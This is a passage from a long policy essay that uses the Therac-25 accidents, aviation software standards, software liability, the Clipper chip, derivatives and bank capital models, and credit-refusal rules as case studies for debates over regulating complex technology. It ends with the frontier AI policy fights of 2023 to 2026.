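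AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error and again said that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after Hager explained how fast to type.

A different fault caused the last known accident, in Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter each time, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th time it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed a button at exactly that moment. AECL fixed the fault by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number instead.

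Accounts differ on how many people the machine hurt. Leveson's earlier paper on steam engines, reprinted by IEEE PSES, gives seven accidents, but the 1993 investigation traced the cases one by one and documented six. Three of the six patients died from their overdoses. A fourth, the Hamilton patient, died of cancer, though the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement. The other two survived with lasting injuries. The engineering magazine Create Digital counts four deaths, which is correct only if it includes the Hamilton patient.

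### The regulators' response

The FDA had not tested the Therac-25 before it went on sale. AECL only had to show that it was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market, even though the Therac-25 lacked safeguards that older machines had. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked for changes, including one that would have stopped operators from resuming treatment with a single key after a dose error. AECL instead reduced the number of times operators could resume this way from five to three.

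After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals by letter to remove the cap from the key that operators used for corrections and to tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. In May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan, which went through five revisions. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single test plan existed.

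The regulator then made the complexity argument itself. In an internal memo of February 1987, quoted by Leveson and Turner, an FDA official wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency's device centre to find every way the software might fail. The FDA concluded that the machine needed protection independent of the software. It had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessively strong pulse. Edward Miller, another FDA official, later said that the agency could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

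The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence that hardware interlocks work. It contained the same fault that killed the two patients in Tyler. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, new students kept triggering the fault by editing prescriptions in odd ways. The machine's protective circuits stopped the beam and blew fuses, and nobody was hurt.

### Software that someone can check

Regulators can also require software to be simple where lives depend on it. Leveson's paper on steam engines compares two computer systems for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Ontario Hydro's system in Canada had about 6,000 lines of code, used only straightforward programming techniques and kept established safety principles from the earlier hardware. Its engineers could analyse the code mathematically as well as test it. The system for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and several hundred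 microprocessors, and it handled normal control as well as shutdown. Leveson objected that nobody could verify so much code with the most rigorous methods, and that the design broke the rule that a safety system should be independent of the normal controls.

Checking even 6,000 lines took so long that it delayed the Canadian plant's licence. Sizewell B began operating in 1995 with a second shutdown system that did not use computers, which made the plant less dependent on the larger program. Neither plant has had a serious accident, so the comparison shows which software was easier to check but not which plant was safer.

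The number of lines is also only a rough guide to a program's simplicity. The Therac-25's program had to fit into 32K of memory, but several parts of it ran at the same time and changed the same stored values. Leveson (1995) concludes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that standard testing would probably not have found the program's known faults. A useful simplicity rule would therefore have to cover how a program's parts interact as well as its length.

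Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and experiments have cast doubt on whether the failures are independent. The hardware in the Therac-20 helped because a circuit that measures a beam does not fail in the same ways as a program that sets one.

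### Aviation's DO-178

Aircraft makers cannot keep all their safety-critical software as small as Ontario Hydro's. They follow DO-178, a standard first published in 1982 by RTCA, a private standards body whose committees include manufacturers and regulators. The FAA accepts it as one way to meet its rules. Under the current version, DO-178C, from 2011, the maker first works out what would happen if the software failed. The worse the outcome, the more evidence it must supply.

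| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check | What tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A crash with many deaths | 71 | 30 | Each condition changes a decision by itself |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Minor injuries or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 | Every instruction runs |
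| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set coverage |

The coverage rule for level A is a practical substitute for testing every combination of conditions. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low, is descending and has its wheels up. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition affects the result. One test has all three conditions true, and each of the other three makes a different condition false. With twenty such conditions, 21 tests are enough, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

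DO-178 does not turn this evidence into a failure rate, which is sensible given Butler and Finelli's results. But a program can meet every DO-178 objective and still do the wrong thing if someone misjudged the danger or wrote the wrong requirements. According to Leveson, nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements. MCAS, for example, worked as Boeing had specified. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than a hundred people, because its designers had not allowed for a particular pattern of false sensor data.

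Leveson also warns that standards become outdated when they name specific techniques. DO-178 partly avoids this by setting objectives and leaving much of the method to the maker. No investigation is publicly known to have traced a fatal airline crash to a coding mistake in level A software. But airliners also have backup systems and trained pilots, so the standard alone does not explain this record.

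### From "as is" to product liability

Most software runs outside aircraft, reactors and medical devices, and its makers have had far fewer duties. They commonly license it "as is", without promising that it is free of errors, and limit any compensation to the price paid. American courts have often enforced such terms. In the 1990s a construction company, M. A. Mortenson, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the fault and had sent a corrected version to some other customers, but in 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that Mortenson could recover no more than the licence fee.

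Timberline had already found and fixed this defect, so the belief that defects are inevitable does not justify that result. In an article excerpted in *A Fire Code for Software?* (Tockey 2018), the engineer Jack Ganssle accepts that no method of writing software will solve every problem, but says that chaotic methods guarantee faulty code.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, makes a similar distinction. Makers may not sell a product with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, and they must fix new ones for a support period that is normally at least five years. The act does not require them to have found every flaw. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The act set this duty to begin in September 2026 and most of its other requirements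 to apply from December 2027. Makers can assess most products themselves, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment.

The Python Software Foundation and other open-source groups objected that the first draft could make volunteers responsible for free code that companies later built into their products. They objected to specific wording, and lawmakers changed it. The final act exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity and gives lighter duties to the foundations that support it.

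The EU's new product liability directive goes further than the Cyber Resilience Act on compensation. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the maker was careless, and makers cannot use a licence to remove this right. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume the defect, which shifts the burden of proof to the maker.

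The maker still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses or claims by companies, so it would not have helped Mortenson.

### Whether makers should pay

Supporters of liability argue that makers can prevent defects more cheaply than their customers can, but have little reason to do so while customers bear the losses. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, while accepting that even the best security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability. Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. Much of what Leveson and Turner learned about the Therac-25 came from lawsuits and sworn testimony.

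Opponents reply that it is often unfair to blame one company. A product may contain code from hundreds of suppliers, and the damage may depend on a criminal's attack or a customer who ignored an update. A small firm that sells a cheap program could face claims far larger than its income, whereas a large one can buy insurance. Fear of being sued also encourages secrecy. Leveson and Turner found that it made details of serious engineering mistakes hard to obtain, the same problem that led Congress to keep aviation accident findings out of court.

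The case for liability is strongest when a maker knew of a dangerous fault and did not fix it or warn anyone, and weakest when liability would require defect-free software. Little evidence yet shows whether liability makes ordinary software safer. The Therac-25 lawsuits whose outcomes Leveson and Turner report ended in private settlements, so they left no court ruling for other makers to follow.

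### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decode them. The government would split each chip's secret key into two parts and give them to two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. This time the government was offering the technology, and outside experts said it would not work as promised.

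At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's key, and a checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum, a short number, to check that the block was genuine, and did not decode the call if the checksum was wrong. This was meant to stop people from using the encryption without giving the police access.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the government's encryption while leaving the police with useless data. The system checked a block of data with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze's test device could try one block every 38 thousandths of a second, so it would find a false one that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The delay made the trick awkward for telephone calls but practical for some other uses, such as sending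 files.

A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw, but other objections were harder to meet. A central store of keys would attract spies and thieves, and criminals could simply use other encryption. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council advised the government not to promote key escrow aggressively until it had more experience with the method. By then the chip had few buyers. The administration tried for some years to encourage other forms of escrow through its export rules, then lifted most export controls on encryption in 2000.

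The critics were wrong about some things. Some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in Skipjack, the chip's secret encryption method. The agency published the method in 1998, and researchers have not found a practical shortcut for breaking it. Many people also opposed the chip because they did not want the government to be able to listen at all, an objection that better engineering could not have answered.

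Blaze's objection was useful because it named a part, gave a number and described an experiment that others could repeat to check whether he was right. A broad objection can be just as specific. In 1997 Blaze and ten other experts argued that a national system for recovering keys would be too complex to run securely. They listed what it would have to do, such as work with thousands of products and answer police requests within two hours at any time. Supporters could have replied by building a trial system that met those requirements.

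Technical detail does not by itself make a claim testable. AECL's letter to the Yakima hospital gave two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, but the hospital could not check them. When the machine's users later asked to see the source code, AECL refused. Hager was able to prove the company wrong because he had the machine and an operator who remembered which keys she had pressed.

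## Finance from 1996: derivatives and banks' own risk models

Banks usually know more about the risks in their contracts and loans than their supervisors do, much as AECL knew more about its software than the hospitals did. In 1996 regulators began to use that knowledge by letting large banks calculate some of their own capital requirements. Two years later American officials fought over whether to regulate privately negotiated derivatives. The officials who opposed regulation won, and they argued mostly about the law and the skill of the traders rather than that the market was too complicated for regulators.

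### The dispute of 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a rate that moves with the market, and fears that the rate will rise. A bank agrees to pay the company the market rate on $10 million each year, and the company agrees to pay the bank a fixed 5%. If the market rate goes to 7%, the bank owes the difference of $200,000 a year, which covers the company's extra interest. This contract is a swap, and it is an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative because the two sides negotiate it privately instead of trading a standard contract on an exchange. Neither side hands over the $10 million, called the notional amount, but the company loses its protection if the bank fails.

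In 1998 Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The agency regulates futures, which are standard contracts traded on exchanges. On 7 May it released a request for comment, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). It cited an industry survey that put the notional value of the main types of over-the-counter (OTC) derivative at $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Their market value was about 3% of that, or $860 billion. The CFTC had exempted most swaps between institutions from its rules in 1993, partly because each contract was individually negotiated. Since then some contracts had become more standardised, and less experienced customers had entered the market.

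The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades, and whether clearing houses should handle swaps. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would not apply any new restrictions to existing contracts.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt replied the same day in a joint statement from the Treasury Department (1998). They expressed "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction, and worried that its action "may increase the legal uncertainty concerning certain types of OTC derivatives". They did not claim that officials were unable to understand the contracts.

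Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, explained the legal problem to senators that summer (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*). American law required futures to trade on an exchange, so a court might refuse to enforce a private futures contract. If swaps were futures, the CFTC could exempt most of them, but not those based on company shares and many other securities. The losing party to such a swap might then refuse to pay. The securities firms' trade body (SIA, 1998) also argued that the agency lacked jurisdiction and that Congress should decide.

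Summers also relied on market discipline, the idea that traders who risk their own money will watch one another. He said the parties to most of these contracts appeared "eminently capable of protecting themselves from fraud and counterparty insolvencies". He warned that dealers were starting to move business abroad, and said that "proponents of such regulation must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". He used the phrase "complex and fragile" for the legal understandings on which the market had grown.

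The CFTC came closest to making a complexity argument, but it used complexity as a reason for closer scrutiny. It wrote that OTC derivatives, "like any complex financial instrument, can present significant risks if misused or misunderstood".

The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC asked Congress to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while officials studied the market. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, objected on 24 July that a similar House bill would prevent her agency from acting in an emergency. An emergency came two months later, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives of more than $1 trillion in notional value, nearly collapsed. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to save it. They were the sophisticated institutions that Summers had described, but they had traded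 with the fund without knowing its total positions.

Congress imposed the standstill anyway that October. Born left office in 1999. That November, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC jointly recommended excluding most swaps between professionals from the commodities law. A Senate committee took up these "unanimous findings" the next year. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 kept most OTC derivatives between large or wealthy parties outside the CFTC's control. It also barred the SEC from writing preventive rules for swaps based on securities, although the SEC could still pursue fraud.

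The legal objection was sound, because uncertainty about whether a contract is enforceable endangers the market. But Congress could have removed that uncertainty by declaring swaps lawful and naming a regulator for them. The case for having no regulator depended on market discipline, which the hedge fund had just given good reason to doubt.

### Derivatives in the crisis of 2008

The derivatives that did the most damage in 2008 were credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. The insurance group AIG had sold such protection on about $78 billion of securities, many of them backed by risky American mortgages. It did not set money aside at the outset as an insurer would, but it had promised to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. When both happened, AIG ran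 short of cash, and on 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion.

Credit default swaps let investors bet on mortgages they did not own, so losses on one set of home loans could hit several investors at once. Because nobody collected full records of who owed what to whom, each bank had reason to fear that the others were about to fail.

Derivatives did not cause the bad home lending, though, or banks' use of overnight borrowing to fund long-term investments. AIG lost billions more by buying mortgage bonds with cash from a separate business that lent out securities. Interest-rate swaps, like the one in the example, made up a little over half of the OTC market by notional value and caused few of the losses. Some fears about credit default swaps were exaggerated. When Lehman Brothers failed, the central register listed $72 billion of swaps on its debt, but most dealers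 had both bought and sold protection, so only $5.2 billion changed hands in the settlement.

Congress appointed a commission to explain the crisis, and in 2011 six of its ten members concluded that OTC derivatives had contributed significantly to it and that the act of 2000 had been a turning point. The other four dissented, and three of them put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble. It is uncertain whether Born could have prevented AIG's failure. Summers had listed credit derivatives among the contracts that the CFTC might have no power to exempt, so the agency would probably have needed a new law to regulate them properly. Reporting and capital rules, two of the subjects she raised, would at least have exposed AIG's position earlier or made it more expensive to build.

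### Why regulators accepted banks' models

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed that banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a rule its members would write into national law. Each type of asset had a fixed weight, such as 0% for the bonds of most rich governments and 100% for loans to companies. A loan to a solid manufacturer therefore needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier loan, which could pay more interest.

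The committee first proposed equally simple rules for the risk of losses on traded bonds, shares and currencies. Banks objected that the rules made no allowance for hedges, which are positions that gain when others lose, and that their own models measured the risk better. Their objection was a reasonable form of the claim that no single measure fits all uses, and the committee accepted it in 1996. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could now set its capital using its own model, which estimated the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred.

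Supervisors could check this kind of model. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three losses larger than it estimated. If it produced five or more, the bank's requirement usually went up. An accurate model would produce that many by chance about 11% of the time, so the test was imperfect, but it produced a result within a year. The test was less useful for a crisis because the models were based on recent prices. In 2007 and 2008, many banks lost far more than their models had predicted.

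The second Basel agreement, which took effect in 2007, extended the use of internal models to ordinary loans. Banks estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned this into a risk weight. These estimates are much harder to check than forecasts of daily trading losses. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of default, when the true chance is 0.2%. On average, two borrowers will default each year instead of one. But even if the bank's estimate were right, two or more would default in about a quarter of years, so a supervisor who saw two defaults could not conclude that the model was wrong. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, but in a recession many default together.

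After the crisis the Basel Committee kept the models but limited how much capital they could save a bank. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The leverage ratio ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, including some commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. For a bank with assets of 100, all of them company loans with a standard weight of 100%, the sums are:

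| Rule | Calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight of 100% | 100 × 100% × 8% | 8.0 |
| Bank's model gives a weight of 30% | 100 × 30% × 8% | 2.4 |
| Output floor of 72.5% | 100 × 72.5% × 8% | 5.8 |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | 100 × 3% | 3.0 |

The bank has to satisfy every limit that applies to it, so the highest one sets its capital requirement. Under the model and the leverage ratio alone, it needs 3, and a loss of 4 would wipe it out. With the output floor as well, it needs 5.8 and would survive that loss. (Real requirements add further buffers, and the leverage ratio counts only the better-quality capital.) Once the floor sets the requirement, the bank gains nothing by reporting even lower risk, but it also can't reduce the requirement by making its loans safer than the floor assumes.

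### One borrower, two estimates

Model-based regulation gives banks a financial reason to report low risks, much as auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report low pollution because the plants they audited paid them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether German banks responded to this incentive. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data used internal models, but they made about half of the loans.

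Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time over several years. During that period, a bank's capital depended on its own estimates for some loans and on the fixed weights for others, but it had to estimate the chance of default for all of them. Two banks might therefore lend to the same company in the same year when only one of them could save capital by reporting a low risk. Their estimates should have been about the same, because both were predicting whether the same company would default.

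For the same company in the same year, the estimates of default risk that affected required capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, this cut the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending from about €6 to €5.20. The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most. In the safest quarter of model-based loans, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

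That total is a rough estimate. The data cover 2008 to 2012, which includes a severe recession, and a model meant to be right on average over many years would look too optimistic in such a period. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company avoids this problem, because the recession affected both.

The banks may instead have underestimated risk unintentionally. The bank whose model gives a company the lowest risk estimate may offer the best terms and win its business, so a bank will tend to hold loans whose risk it has underestimated. But the banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

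They found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply, which supervisors would have noticed. The errors were concentrated in new loans. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They think banks used the discretion the rules gave them, for example by leaving out unfavourable impressions of a borrower that no outsider could check. The supervisors had hundreds of models to approve, examined them one by one and did not see the interest rates. Like the FAA with Boeing's engineers, they kept the final decision but lacked some of the information they needed to make it.

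Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Some of that extra lending may have been useful, but the study does not measure whether its benefits outweighed the thinner capital. It also does not show that every bank abused its model to the same degree, and the larger banks among the 45 tended to report higher risks for the same company than the smaller ones.

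### Simple and complex measures

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simpler rules in a 2012 paper, *The Dog and the Frisbee*. They argued that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of its flight, and that regulators might do better with simple rules too. They pointed out that the first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616. They estimated that the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital ratio had risen from a handful to more than 200 million.

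They then took about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, and tested which measure of capital best distinguished the banks that later failed or needed rescue from those that survived. The simple leverage ratio distinguished them to a statistically significant degree, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. They suggested that a formula with many inputs can fit past data closely by picking up chance patterns that never recur. This danger is serious because data on bank failures are scarce.

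Their result has an important weakness. In 2006 most of these banks had to meet a risk-weighted requirement, but only a few countries also set a minimum leverage ratio. Banks had spent years adjusting their assets to improve the risk-weighted figure, which made that figure less informative. If regulators had relied on the leverage ratio instead, banks would have adjusted to that. American and European accounting rules also treat derivatives differently, so American and European banks' leverage ratios are not strictly comparable. The sample is also small, with a hundred banks in a single crisis.

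Using the leverage ratio alone would also bring back the problem of 1988 in a worse form, because a government bond and a speculative property loan would need the same capital. A bank at the limit would do better to sell the bond and make the loan. In 2025 American regulators relaxed their extra leverage requirement for the largest banks because it discouraged those banks from holding and trading government bonds.

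The Basel Committee had already decided to use both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted requirement. Using both also seems to fit the evidence best, because a bank that makes its loans look safe still has to meet the leverage ratio, and one that chooses risky loans has to meet the risk-weighted requirement.

### Clearing houses and stress tests

After the 2008 crisis the United States and Europe required dealers to send many standard derivatives through clearing houses, an idea the CFTC had raised ten years earlier. A clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer in each contract. Suppose bank A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10. If one of them fails, the other two may panic. When all three contracts go through a clearing house, the debts cancel. The clearing house also collects collateral, called margin, from each member, and a shared fund covers losses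 that a failed member's margin does not.

In 2008 the clearing house LCH had about 66,000 of Lehman's interest-rate swaps on its books, with a notional value of $9 trillion. It closed or transferred them within about three weeks and used only part of Lehman's margin, so no other member lost money on them. This is good evidence that clearing works for simple contracts with a ready market.

A clearing house also concentrates risk. In 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the other members' shared fund lost about €107 million. Clearing houses also demand more margin when prices swing, and in March 2020 their margin calls added to the strain on firms already short of cash.

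Clearing would probably not have covered AIG's most dangerous contracts. A clearing house has to value every contract each day, and AIG and its customers disagreed for months about what its mortgage swaps were worth. The complexity argument was correct in this respect. Regulators responded by requiring dealers to exchange margin on many contracts that no clearing house accepts. Officials can apply that rule without understanding each contract, but the two sides still have to agree on a price.

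In a stress test, the supervisor assumes a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose. The United States ran its first big public test in early 2009. Supervisors tested 19 banks and found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Investors regained some confidence, partly because of the test and partly because the Treasury had promised to supply the money if the banks could not raise it.

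A stress test is only as good as its scenario. European supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks in July 2010, and by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The main American scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but the main scenario would not have tested for its biggest problem.

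The Federal Reserve long kept much of its stress test method private so that banks could not arrange their assets to suit it. This time it was banks that objected to a model they could not inspect, because it set their capital requirements, and in December 2024 their trade groups sued. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make the test more transparent. American Banker's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports a vote of 6 to 1.

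The Federal Reserve Board will now invite public comment each year on its stress-test scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's requirement on the average of two years of results, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report from the Chinese financial press. The Federal Reserve expects the averaging to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test.

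Publishing a model is useful because outside experts can find its mistakes. But the German study supports Barr's concern, because banks there adapted to a formula they could see. If the models are published, keeping some scenarios secret until the test would make it less predictable.

### The Basel rules in 2026

The Basel Committee agreed the output floor in 2017, and countries are still putting it into effect. The European Union began applying it at 50% in January 2025, and the floor is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027.

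In 2023, US regulators proposed a version that would have stopped banks from using their own models for the risk of loan defaults and raised the affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16%. Banks campaigned hard against it. A milder plan in 2024 would have raised requirements for the largest banks by a projected 9%. In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The agreement is now nine years old, and the slow pace has had more to do with the cost of capital than with doubts about whether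 regulators understand banks.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Banks also use models to decide who gets a loan, and American law makes the lender responsible for explaining a refusal, however complex the model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. It might have to say that the applicant's debts were too large for their income.

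A lender can easily explain a refusal based on a simple scorecard. If an applicant gets 20 of 80 points for repayment history, 10 of 50 for existing debts and 40 of 60 for income, the largest shortfalls are in history and debts, and the lender can report those. Refusals by more complicated models are harder to explain because the inputs interact. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both high debts and a short time in their job. A refused applicant could have got the loan by changing either one, so neither is the main reason, but the lender can name both. With hundreds of interacting inputs, different methods of dividing responsibility among them can produce different lists of reasons.

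In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a circular that lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit applies whatever technology they use, and that they may not use a model too complicated for them to meet it. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB added that lenders could not just tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if that item did not reflect the actual reason.

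The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on unrelated subjects. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. The circulars had only interpreted the law, so withdrawing them did not repeal the duty to give reasons. Neither the act nor the regulation makes an exception for complex models. A refused applicant can still sue a lender that gives no reasons, and NCLC (2025), a group of consumer lawyers, advises colleagues on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

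An applicant who does receive reasons has little means of checking them. A lender could name two plausible factors that hardly affected the decision, and to find out, someone would have to change those factors in the model and see whether its answer changed. Applicants normally cannot ask to run that test, although bank examiners can.

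## The argument applied to frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A lender's model usually uses a few hundred facts about an applicant. A frontier AI model such as Claude or GPT-6 accepts almost any text, and its answer depends on an enormous set of numbers called parameters, which no engineer chose individually. Training first adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks and behaving as its makers want. The makers can test the finished model, but they cannot tell from its parameters why it gave a particular answer. The complexity argument therefore fits frontier AI better than it fit most earlier technologies. Since 2023 people have made all five versions of the argument about frontier AI, though several of the largest developers now ask for regulation.

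### Schmidt and the fight over SB 1047

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI was too new and too hard for people outside the industry to understand. He said there was "no one in the government who can get it right". He thought companies should set the first limits and the government could build a regulatory structure around them later. Governments employed few specialists at the time, but they can hire more, and Britain began doing so that year. Some in the industry also disagreed with Schmidt. Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models.

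In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor each year, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. Most of these requirements were management-based.

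OpenAI objected mainly that the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate frontier AI. Meta and several investors feared that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from releasing models for anyone to download. Better knowledge of how the models work would not have settled either objection.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, did make a complexity argument. He said that safety depends on how people use a technology, and gave the example of an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. This is the claim that no single measure fits all uses. It is right about lending, where the danger depends on what a bank does with a model's answer. But the boiler code covered boilers in both sawmills and shoe factories, because a boiler could explode in either. A model that can break into other people's computers is similarly dangerous,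 since it has that ability in every use.

Other critics correctly objected that a developer cannot shut down a copy running on a stranger's computer, and legislators limited the duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California complained that the bill relied on safety standards nobody had written yet, a version of the claim that nobody knows enough. Congress also lacked detailed standards for steamboats in 1852 and left the details to its supervising inspectors, though they could draw on decades of experience with boilers.

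Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them, which is again the claim about uses. He also made the claim about pace, writing that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He added that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was rejecting this bill's approach, not regulation in general.

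### Howell and Dickinson

The clearest statement of the claim that nobody knows why the technology fails is Bronwyn Howell's *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic* (2024), an opinion article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Howell argued that models, the companies that adapt them and the people who use them form a system whose behaviour nobody can predict by studying the parts separately. Even a model's creators cannot explain why it produced a particular false statement, which makes such errors hard to prevent. Howell concluded that European and American rules dealt only with risks already identified, and called for "regulatory humility".

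Howell also cited an estimate that even the most truthful models then available gave incorrect information about 20% of the time. Researchers could measure that rate without explaining the errors, and a performance-based rule requires only the measurement. Howell's point about interacting systems is stronger, because testing one product at a time will miss harm that arises when products interact. Howell asked governments to stop treating their rules as an assurance of safety, not to drop them.

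Dickinson, who mostly makes the claim about pace, thinks existing law can deal with chatbots and deepfakes because "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." One of his examples of a bad new law is Mississippi's requirement that social-media companies check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state afterwards. This is good evidence that compliance costs burden small firms most, but it doesn't show that lawmakers misunderstood the technology.

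Under general law, someone who sues a frontier AI developer for negligence must normally show what the developer did wrong, which is difficult if the developer does not know why the model acted as it did. Courts can ease that burden of proof, but some of the harms that worry AI developers would be too large for any company to pay for.

### Developers who ask for limits

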